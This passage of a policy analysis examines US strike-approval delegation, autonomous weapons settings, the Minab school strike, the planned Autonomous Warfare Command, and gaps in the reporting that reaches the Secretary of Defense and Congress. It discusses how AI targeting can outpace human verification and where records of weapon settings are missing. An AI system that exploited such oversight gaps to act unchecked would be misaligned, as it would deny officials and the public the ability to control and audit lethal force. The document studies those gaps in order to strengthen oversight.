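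Strikes in Somalia increased after both relaxations of the approval rules. Africa Command announced 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019, and the number rose again from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025. Delegation probably made the increases easier, but a president who wants more strikes is likely to give commanders more missions as well as more freedom. In 2025, Somali forces were also conducting a major offensive against Islamic State in the north. The strike counts do not show how many civilians died, and Africa Command has often reported fewer civilian deaths than outside monitors have.

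### The drug boats

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing all 11 people aboard. President Trump said it was carrying drugs from Venezuela. The Coast Guard had usually stopped such boats, sometimes by shooting out their engines, and arrested the crews. His administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and could attack them as enemies. Many legal experts reject this argument because drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack.

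In December 2025 the White House said that Hegseth had authorized Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, to carry out the attack. The first strike left two survivors in the water, and Bradley ordered a second, which killed them. Hegseth, who supported Bradley's decision, said he had watched the first strike live, gone to another meeting and learned of the second a couple of hours later.

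The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The White House maintained that Bradley had acted within the law and his authority. A Secretary can evidently approve an operation and still be absent for its most disputed decision. In this case, that decision came after everyone could see that the first strike had left survivors.

Trump announced the attack the same day, with a video. The public learned of the second strike almost three months later, mainly through reporting by The Washington Post, and Congress then fought to obtain the orders and the full video. By the end of 2025 US forces had attacked at least 35 boats and killed at least 115 people, but the effect on the supply of drugs is much less clear.

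### Iran and the Minab school

Nobody outside the government knows who could approve strikes in the operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or whether Hegseth changed the level of approval required. His promise two days later of "no stupid rules of engagement" does not answer either question.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 175 children and teachers, according to Iranian officials cited by Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that Bellingcat, an investigative group, identified a missile striking the naval base beside the school as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. People choose a Tomahawk's target, so there is no sign that an autonomous weapon selected the school.

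The reported cause was outdated information. The school building had once belonged to the base, but between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and gained public entrances and a painted sports field. Just Security notes that the change was visible in publicly available satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that coding to create the coordinates without checking it against current images.

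The staff may also have had too much to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that the military had added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of them.

A separate article on Just Security argues that investigators should also consider the environment senior leaders created, including Hegseth's attacks on restrictive ROE. This is reasonable, since officers who expect praise for speed may check less. But no public evidence shows that anyone skipped the check because of what Hegseth said, or that looser rules allowed a strike that stricter ones would have stopped. Someone needed to ask how old the information was, but a four-star officer who received a target package labeled "naval base" could have approved it as easily as a colonel.

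The mistake could still violate the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Lawfare concludes that applying this duty to the reported facts "does not bode well for the United States."

Before the Pentagon released any findings on the strike on a school in Iran, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. The Pentagon then ordered a more senior investigation. Admiral Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but that is hard to reconcile with reports that the school had a fence and separate entrances. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’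 behind US strike* (2026) relayed a claim that US officials knew within hours that the military was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, so the claim needs confirmation from another source.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September doubted whether human approval of AI targeting was enough to ensure control. Their concern covered software that only makes recommendations as well as autonomous weapons. As AI identifies and recommends more targets, people have less time to intervene. An officer who has 20 seconds for each recommendation can formally refuse it but is unlikely to discover that a naval base is now a school.

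### The case for delegation and the case for central control

Delegation saves time, which matters because a target may move before a request reaches Washington, as the radars would in the worked case. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that on the first night of the Afghan war in 2001, a drone found a convoy thought to be carrying the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but Central Command did not approve an attack in time. Military officials disputed parts of this account.

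Local commanders may also know more, because they can talk to the unit that saw the target and may recognize that a crowd is a wedding. But their information can be wrong. In August 2021, officers with delegated authority watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike destroyed it. They believed it carried explosives for an attack on the airport. The driver worked for an aid organization, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

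Central approval leaves the decision to officials who can weigh a strike against diplomacy that a local commander knows nothing about. The request also gives other agencies a chance to object. But senior officials may approve every request they receive, as Rumsfeld did in 2003.

Some military writers want to extend delegation to AI. An article in War on the Rocks proposes treating AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as subordinates of unit commanders, who would test them on real missions and bear the risk. The proposal draws partly on the writer's experience at home with agents that buy underpriced computer hardware. That experience may be useful for organizing software, but a mistaken strike is much more serious than a bad purchase.

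Military Strategy Magazine describes a worry that commanders may carry out the decisions of AI systems they do not understand. If that happens, moving approval to a lower rank would give power to the software and its designers as well as to the commander.

### One approval for many attacks

In most of these cases, an official who delegated approval expected a person to consider each strike. With autonomous weapons, a colonel might approve 200 attacks at once without knowing where any of them would occur.

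Casualty limits for single strikes would miss most of the risk when one approval covers many attacks. Suppose a colonel must ask a general before any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians. The colonel approves 200 munitions, and each attack is expected to kill 0.1 civilians. No attack comes close to the limit, but the mission would be expected to kill 20 civilians. The limit would therefore have to apply to the total expected deaths from all the attacks that a single approval allows.

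Errors also become more likely to repeat. If 100 pilots each have a 1 percent chance of misidentifying a target, independently of one another, they make one mistake on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If 100 munitions share a target list that has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that makes every attack wrong, the average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 1 percent chance of 100. An official who looks only at the average error rate would think the two missions equally risky.

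The difference would usually be smaller. Pilots share intelligence too, and one bad entry in a list would rarely misdirect every attack. But outdated coding like that in the Minab case could send many weapons to similar buildings before anyone noticed. After the first bad strike, a commander can call off pilots but not munitions that have lost their communication links.

The approving officer's rank is therefore a poor measure of how much power an order delegates. An order that delegates approval of autonomous attacks should also limit the number of munitions and how long they can search, as the draft request for the radar hunt does. It could require the commander to check the results of the first launch before approving another. This would slow attacks somewhat, but far less than asking Washington about each one.

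Software for planning and targeting could need similar limits. CSIS points out that NSPM-11, the President's June memorandum on military AI, places accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems to be controllable, so that people can monitor results and correct problems. A colonel responsible for 200 attacks can hardly correct problems during them if the results arrive only after the last attack.

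### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, could also come to approve such attacks. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the President a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability.

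No decision has been made public on whether the command would run operations or only supply forces. The approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the November memo, is mostly about building and sustaining cheap uncrewed weapons with industry, but it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". The published descriptions do not give the command a region, a war plan or a role in ROE.

Most of the evidence suggests that Autowarcom will supply autonomous systems rather than fight with them. A Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026) describes the command as dedicated to "building and providing" autonomous capabilities for the whole military. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth justified it mainly by the slowness of the Pentagon's buying process. But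 he also spoke of fusing procurement with operations, and *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the department's own release, calls it a "functional combatant command". Functional commands differ in how much they fight, so that label doesn't show whether Autowarcom will have a combat role.

US Special Operations Command is a likely model for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, since it has its own budget and buying powers. By law, special operations take place under the regional commander unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. Cyber Command, by contrast, conducts many operations itself. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the new command, which would fit either model.

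If the new command only supplies forces, a regional commander would request the ROE and decide how to use the weapons. The new command could still have a large influence by choosing the default settings and training the operators. If the new command runs operations, its commander would need ROE for them and would presumably have the same powers to request and approve measures as other combatant commanders. The same headquarters would then buy a weapon, promote it and decide when to use it, which would weaken an independent check.

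The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, have been clearer about delegating purchases. In an October letter, they promised to move buying decisions and money to frontline units, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Under the permissive default, more freedom to buy autonomous weapons could also mean more freedom to use them, although the change does not itself give those units permission to attack anyone.

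Critics also worry about testing. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible, and quotes a budget watchdog who thinks the command's purpose is to avoid oversight. The command's published purpose is faster adaptation, and battlefield use reveals faults that test ranges miss. An autonomous prototype would normally still need senior review under Directive 3000.09 before being tested in battle.

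The plan also depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs statutory authorization, but federal law already lets the President establish combatant commands, and Trump used that power for Space Command in his first term. New legislation may therefore matter mainly for the service-like powers over money, purchasing and personnel that Hegseth wants. According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, the start-up money is also uncertain because it is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

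According to the November memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. In context this probably refers to buying and managing weapons, but the wording could also cover approving attacks. Although Hegseth could not delegate a power that only Congress can grant, he could use a classified message to delegate some approvals that his own orders now reserve for him.

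## What the Secretary of Defense and civilian staff can see

The Secretary of Defense is supposed to hear when commanders change the written rules for an operation, but the released standing rules don't require anyone to tell the Secretary that a unit has used an autonomous weapon or what settings the unit loaded. The Secretary can order commanders to report both. Without such an order, civilians in the Pentagon have to rely on other reporting systems and on staff with the time and expertise to ask.

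### What commanders have to report

The Department of Defense instruction creates two general reporting duties. Commanders must notify the Secretary of restrictions imposed at any level on rules the Secretary approved. Combatant commanders must also report every supplemental measure that did not need the Secretary's approval. Both kinds of notice go through the Chairman, but if time is critical, commanders send notice of a restriction to the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time, or to the Secretary first if they cannot do both.

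The table applies these duties to the hunt for Gray's radars.

| Event | Does the released text require notice to the Secretary? |
|---|---|
| The task force commander forbids autonomous attacks near a village | Yes, as a restriction |
| The combatant commander issues a measure that confines attacks to the box | Yes, as a supplemental measure |
| The commander later cancels the restriction near the village | Not expressly |
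| The task force launches munitions under the permissive default, with no measure in force | No |
| A planner lowers the minimum identification score from 0.9 to 0.7, and no measure sets a minimum | No |

The two "No" answers are inferences from the text, based on the fact that the duties cover restrictions and measures, and a launch under the default or a changed score is neither. A blacked-out paragraph could add a duty. The Secretary would probably learn of the canceled restriction anyway, because Southern Command's sample message canceling a measure is copied to the Secretary.

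Commanders have to report each limit they add to an autonomous weapon, and have nothing to report if they add none. As a result, the Secretary receives more paperwork from cautious commanders than from bold ones.

The rules require reports of some events as well as of rule changes. Unit commanders must report by the quickest practicable means when they take control of migrants, and must notify the Secretary when they defend Americans or their property at sea. The readable text contains no similar requirement for autonomous weapons.

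A notice that does reach the Secretary describes the measure in words, which can leave out the munition's settings. For example, "Attack only positively identified radars" could describe a munition that requires a score of 0.9 or one that requires 0.6. A commander could list the settings in the "additional amplifying remarks" that the message format already allows after a measure, but the readable text does not require this.

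### Other reports that might fill the gap

The simplest remedy would be for the Secretary to use the execute order to require notice, with the settings attached, before the first use of an autonomous weapon in an operation. Execute orders are usually classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any already includes such a requirement.

The military also has an urgent report, called OPREP-3 Pinnacle, for incidents likely to interest national leaders. The instruction requires one, for example, when foreign vessels refuse to stay clear of a US search for lost government property. An autonomous weapon's strike on a school would almost certainly prompt such a report, but a strike on the intended radar might not. The Pentagon's law of war directive, 2311.01, separately requires commanders to report credible information about possible violations.

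Both systems are good at catching disasters, but they are much less likely to reveal a badly chosen setting before it hurts anyone, when the Secretary could most usefully change it.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. It also canceled 2024 guidance requiring agencies to keep a yearly inventory of high-impact AI uses. The new policy could help the Secretary and civilian staff by requiring commands to report how they configure autonomous weapons, or it could require only a list of software. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which might deal with weapons more directly.

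The memorandum's public text is stricter about suppliers than about weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and an agency head who makes an exception must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text requires no such report when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, or when a commander uses such a weapon.

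Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the effort to build the Autonomous Warfare Command, report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent. They can tell him how many drones the services have, but probably not which settings a regional commander used on a particular mission.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer in the Secretary's office would need six records to reconstruct a single attack, and the rules for keeping those records are uneven.

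| Record | Known rule that requires it | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|
| The ROE serial in force | Yes. Staffs must catalog requests and approvals and post current ROE on classified command websites | Any superior commander and the Secretary; the Joint Staff should already have the notices |
| The weapon's approved conditions of use | Partly. Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval, or documentation of an exemption, but prescribes no format for either | The senior reviewers, starting with the policy office, which receives the requests |
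| The settings loaded for the mission | None in the directive or the released ROE instruction | Any superior commander and the Secretary; the directive names no staff office |
| The history of changes | Partly. The directive requires testing after changes to the weapon, but does not mention a log of mission settings | The program office and testers for software changes; the chain of command for settings |
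| Who authorized each change | None in either document for mission settings | The chain of command |
| Engagement logs | Partly. The directive requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, and data collection after initial testing if the test office directs it | The test office for the data it orders; the directive does not define "relevant personnel" |

"None" means that these two documents contain no such rule, though a military service, a weapon program or a classified order may have one. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their important decisions and actions, which plausibly include weapon logs. But it does not specify what a munition should record before it destroys itself, and a munition that transmits nothing while Gray jams its link may leave no log at all.

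The Secretary can demand any of these records because the law gives the Secretary authority over the whole department. An under secretary, however, is not in the operational chain of command, so a policy official on the Secretary's civilian staff who wants a task force's settings normally has to ask through the Joint Staff or get the Secretary to order their release.

The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to see the department's records. The Secretary may stop an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

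The change history may not capture changes to a weapon's settings. The Pentagon's engineering rules require program managers to control a weapon's configuration, which should leave a record of software versions. But a planner who lowers the minimum score from 0.9 to 0.7 on a menu may not change the software version. The program office's records would then show no change, even though the weapon would behave quite differently over a road.

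Recent rules may have the same gap. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. A reviewer should check whether it requires record-keeping, but rules about writing code might not apply to a planner who writes none. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That covers a supplier's update but not an officer's choice from a menu.

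With all six records, the reviewer can make three comparisons:

- The settings against the approved conditions. A camera-only search may fall outside what the senior reviewers approved.
- The settings against the ROE. If a new serial banned attacks near the road at 23:00 and a munition launched at 22:30 hit a truck there at 23:40, the reviewer needs to know whether it still had a link through which someone could have updated or recalled it.
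- The log against the settings. A munition that attacked at a score of 0.82 when its minimum was 0.9 has a fault, but if its minimum was 0.7, someone chose that risk.

The last comparison shows whether to question an engineer or an officer, but no one can make it without a record of the loaded settings. This is the first missing record to require. Keeping it would take little extra work, since the planning software already has to hold the settings in order to load them.

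### The people who would do the checking

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense directive, the director also sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding. The office therefore strongly influences whether useful engagement logs exist.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military members, and would now have 30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader, so all the cuts were to civilian staff. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more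 than $300 million a year.

A $300 million saving would be over $6 million for each of the 48 lost posts, so most of it would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors or the testing itself. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who had done the review, why 30 was the right number or where the $300 million came from. In October 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

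There is now some evidence of harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive because of the staff reductions, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The finding is about weapons in general, but a commander would find it especially hard to allow for an undocumented shortfall in recognition software.

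The directive requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to monitor AI in autonomous weapons and advise the Secretary about it. The 2021 memo that created the post made its holder the department's senior official for data and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is one of the senior reviewers. The AI officer may now have to raise doubts about a weapon through an official who approved its development.

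The department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO report of 14 October cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The report also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete as of April. Directive 3000.09 requires the senior reviewers to verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with that plan. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

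The department's General Counsel coordinates the legal review of a weapon, and military lawyers in each command advise on the ROE for an operation. In February 2025 Hegseth announced he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said they were not well suited to the job and that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the President's orders. By September he had approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, to help with a backlog of cases.

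Replacing three senior military lawyers barely changes how many lawyers can review a request for rules of engagement, and the law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers. The greater risk is that a major serving as a lawyer in a command center keeps quiet about a questionable weapon setting because senior lawyers lost their jobs. No public evidence shows that this has happened with an autonomous weapon.

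Civilian-harm staff examine attacks that may have killed or injured civilians. They would be the most likely to notice if three mistaken strikes in different places had all hit the same model of farm truck. In March 2025, news organizations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its civilian-harm office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires it to operate. Former staff told ProPublica in 2026 that about 200 people had worked on civilian harm across the military and that more than 90 percent of the effort was gone. They said Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

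Hegseth has presented his wider changes as a way to make the military more lethal and free troops from excessive restrictions. That argument concerns how freely troops should fire, so it is a weak reason to remove the people who find out afterward what the troops hit.

The Under Secretary for Policy oversees how the military develops and uses autonomous weapons. By law, the Under Secretary also helps the Secretary review contingency plans. Policy staff could therefore ask to see the intended weapon settings in a war plan years before anyone uses it, when their questions would not delay an operation.

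During an operation, the Secretary and civilian staff depend on the Joint Staff because notices about ROE pass through the Chairman. President Trump dismissed the Chairman, General Charles Q. Brown, in February 2025, and Hegseth said the President deserved to choose his own advisers. Nothing public suggests that the change affected how the Joint Staff handles these notices.

The Pentagon also announced that month that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent, to save money and concentrate on readiness. That figure covers the whole department, so it does not show how many people left the policy office or the General Counsel's office. A better measure of those offices' capacity would be how many of their staff have both clearance to read the ROE messages and enough training to understand an error rate.

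### Are the settings policy?

The traditional view is that civilians should decide what a military operation is for and leave the details to officers. Samuel Huntington gave the classic defense of this division in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), arguing that civilians keep the military obedient and competent by respecting its professional independence. The ROE instruction similarly directs drafters to give commanders as much flexibility as possible while keeping the rules clear.

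There are good practical reasons to apply this to weapon settings. The task force commander knows the weather, traffic and jamming. A civilian in Washington who sees "0.9" on a form may not know whether it is cautious or reckless. If the Secretary signs off on every value, officers may stop feeling responsible for them. Lyndon Johnson's close control of bombing targets in Vietnam is still the standard cautionary example, and many officers believe it led to deaths without achieving much.

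Eliot Cohen argued the opposite in *Supreme Command* (2002). He found that wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill constantly questioned their generals, including about details. They generally let the generals decide but did not accept that a subject was off limits because it was technical.

Cohen's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for troops. When the Secretary tells soldiers to be reasonably certain of a target, each soldier must judge what that means in the situation, whereas all munitions with the same settings apply the same numerical threshold, which someone chose earlier. A Secretary who approves the phrase without asking about the threshold leaves the larger decision to someone else, as the earlier example of the two thresholds showed. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right also supports this view.

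Only some settings are policy decisions. A useful test is whether changing the setting affects what kinds of people or objects the weapon may attack, how much risk bystanders bear, or whether anyone can still stop the weapon. By this test, target class, identification threshold, abort conditions and the lost-link limit are usually policy decisions, as is the number of munitions if many share the same settings. Moving a search box 2 km to follow a radar is ordinary tactics, unless the new box contains a town.

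The Secretary could approve ranges for those settings and let commanders choose within them. Suppose commands fly 40 autonomous missions a week with seven settings each. Staff in Washington could not properly read all 280 values each week. If 5 percent fell outside the approved ranges, commanders would need approval for those 14 before launch and would only have to record the rest.

A weakness of permitted ranges is that people treat the edge as safe. A score of 0.8 might be acceptable in an empty desert and terrible on a highway. The limit suggested earlier, on the share of flagged vehicles that may be civilian, would avoid this because each commander would have to show that the chosen score meets the limit in that location. The commander would still judge local conditions, while the accountable civilian would decide how much risk is acceptable.

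It also requires someone to measure how often the software is wrong in deserts, on highways and in the rain, and someone in Washington to recognize when a commander's estimate is too optimistic. The Pentagon has been cutting the office best able to do both.

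## What Congress and the public can see

Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress about some lethal operations, changes to Directive 3000.09 and waivers of the senior reviews it requires. These notices don't have to include the ROE for an operation or the settings of a weapon. Members of Congress can request the orders that start an operation, but two senators who requested them for the 2025 boat strikes were still waiting more than a month later. The public usually waits years for a redacted text.

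### What the law requires

Most of these requirements come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The notices go to the "congressional defense committees", which are the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline | What the committees receive | ROE or settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 130f | A "sensitive military operation" | 48 hours after the operation | Written notice | Not required |
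| Fiscal 2020 act, on execute orders | A written request from a committee's chairman or senior minority member | 30 days | Access to the order, which the Secretary may limit in extraordinary circumstances | ROE, if the order contains them |
| Fiscal 2024 act | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it | Not required |
| Fiscal 2025 act | Nothing; the report is annual | Each year through 2029 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including weapons with waivers | Not required |
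| Fiscal 2026 act | A waiver under Directive 3000.09 | 30 days | An unclassified notice with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, plus a classified annex if necessary | Not required |

A committee is likely to get the rules of engagement (ROE) only through the law on execute orders, and only if someone asks. An order may cite a separate ROE message without repeating its text, so a careful request would ask for both the order and the message.

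In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write that Congress has asked for more each year in the last three laws in the table. They also found that the law does not clearly require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon first expected. They recommend requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

The 2024 law applies to the directive update that President Trump ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline for the update, it had to brief the committees by 3 October. Some members may therefore know what is in the new text, even though the public does not.

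In the August 2025 print of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the law on sensitive operations covers only lethal or capture operations that target specific individuals, operations in defense of US forces or foreign partners, and rescues of people held by hostile foreign forces. Until 2021 it exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The law is poorly suited to a weapon that searches for a type of target. The hunt for Gray's radars would probably not qualify, because the munitions attack the equipment of a declared hostile force and nobody is acting in self-defense. A drone boat that fired on boarders probably would qualify, and the committees would hear about it within two days.

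If the task force launched its munitions under the permissive default, Congress might first learn of them from the next annual report. That report must cover the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but it doesn't have to describe the mission, the search area or the minimum identification score.

Congress has stricter reporting rules for cyber weapons. According to PolicyRisk's *§396 Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons*, the Secretary must notify the committees within 48 hours after a military department uses an approved cyber weapon, and must send them the results of legal reviews every quarter. Congress could copy the 48-hour rule for autonomous weapons, but it would have to exclude the guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, or the committees would receive a notice after every attack on a ship. A notice of the first use of each type of weapon in an operation would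 be more useful.

Congress has also asked for ROE directly. The fiscal 2020 act required the Secretary to write a policy on when US forces may defend foreign partners and to report it to the committees within 60 days. The policy had to describe the ROE that applied, list the positions of the officials who make the final decision, and explain how the guidance reaches troops. The report could be classified. The Pentagon then had to give a briefing that illustrated the rules with short scenarios. That format would suit autonomous weapons, because a scenario in which a munition attacks a farm truck is easier to understand than an identification score.

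### The boat strikes as a test

The strikes on alleged drug boats soon tested these powers. The two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jack Reed, wrote to Hegseth on 23 September and 6 October 2025. They asked for the execute orders behind the strikes, the Justice Department's legal opinion, and a list of the groups the administration believed it could attack. On 31 October they published the letters and said the documents had not arrived.

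In November the administration let members read the legal opinion in a secure room. Admiral Bradley showed the video of the first attack to a small group of congressional leaders on 4 December, after The Washington Post reported the second strike on its survivors. They could now argue about what had happened instead of about press reports, but they still disagreed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, found it deeply troubling that US forces had killed shipwrecked men. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the men were trying to right their boat and continue the fight.

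Congress then used the Pentagon's budget to press for the unedited video of the strikes. The fiscal 2026 act withheld a quarter of the travel money for the Secretary's office until the Pentagon gave the video to the Armed Services committees. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers also wanted the orders that authorized the attacks. On 16 December Hegseth said that members of the two committees would see the full video of the first attack, but the public would not. The members saw it the next day. Trump signed the act on 18 December (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), so the penalty had not yet taken effect. The threat of losing the money may have helped, but so did weeks of news coverage.

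It is unclear from public statements whether the committees received every order they had requested, though the outcome for the video is clearer. The orders matter more for studying ROE, because a video shows what happened but not who had authority to decide it.

Withholding travel money is also a mild penalty, and it would probably not force a determined Secretary to hand over an order. Congress uses it for many ordinary complaints. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027, would limit travel money for the Secretary's office, the research under secretary and the Secretary of the Air Force.

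The strikes also exposed a weakness in the notice law. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it. An official could argue that such a strike does not target "specific individuals" and so does not require the 48-hour notice. There is no public sign that the Pentagon made this argument, but it would be stronger for an autonomous weapon that looks only for a type of boat.

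A second argument concerns the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and generally to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. According to The Washington Post, the administration maintained that the boat strikes were not "hostilities", partly because US forces attacked mostly with drones from too far away for anyone on the boats to hurt them. The Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. On this reading, a president could fight a long campaign with uncrewed weapons without the 60-day limit ever applying. Critics answer that attacks are hostilities even when only one side can shoot, and that Congress passed the law to control decisions about war as well as to protect American troops.

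### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense act could change how the military reviews and records the use of autonomous weapons, but the two chambers had not agreed on it as of the latest public records. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July.

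These votes are weak evidence of what Congress thinks of autonomous weapons. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran. The House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which the Senate had already failed to pass.

POGO (2026), a group that monitors government waste and abuse, reported that by 18 September the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by the number of the Senate committee's bill. There was no public sign in early December that the act had become law, so the table below lists only proposals.

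| Provision | Version | What it governs | Does it reach ROE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review and realistic testing | Senate | Fielding | Only by checking that crews can follow them |
| Human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and manual fail-safes | Senate | Design and use | No |
| Records of the data and logic used to select targets | Senate | Use | Indirectly, because investigators could compare the records with the ROE |
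| Compliance with ROE and the law of war | Senate | Use | Yes, but it repeats an existing duty |
| A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Senate | Use | No |
| An updated policy within a year, with procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force | House | Fielding and use | Partly, because it concerns who decides |

None of these provisions would automatically send Congress the ROE for an operation. The most useful one for a reviewer is the requirement for records of target selection, which the Arms Control Association describes. If "logic" in that requirement includes the values that staff load before a mission, the law would require the record missing today. If it covers only the software's general design, nobody could use the record to find out who lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.7.

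The House provision could also prevent some of the confusion over whether commanders, planners or engineers are responsible, because it would require identifying the person who authorized an attack. But the Pentagon would write the procedures, and it could name the commander who launched the weapon without naming the person who chose its settings. The House Armed Services Committee also included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

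The Senate draft described in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons only if people had not exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same flexible standard as in the directive. This is less strict than the headline suggests. The draft would also require commanders to hold "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, which would make it harder for an officer to blame the machine but does not establish which officer is responsible. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

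The Senate committee based much of its text on a bill by Reed and Senator Chris Coons, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The committee may have changed some of the details, but the bill shows what its sponsors wanted:

- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding in consultation with the Vice Chairman. The bill gives the Under Secretary for Policy, who takes part in both reviews today, no role in either.
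- Each verification would expire after three years. A "substantially similar" version of a verified weapon would not need its own.
- The Secretary would report to the committees on the new system every year until 2037.
- People would have to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI, with some exceptions.

The radar hunt would have trouble meeting the last requirement, because nobody can monitor a munition while Gray is jamming its link. But the bill would let the Secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary first found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the committees of the intended use, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

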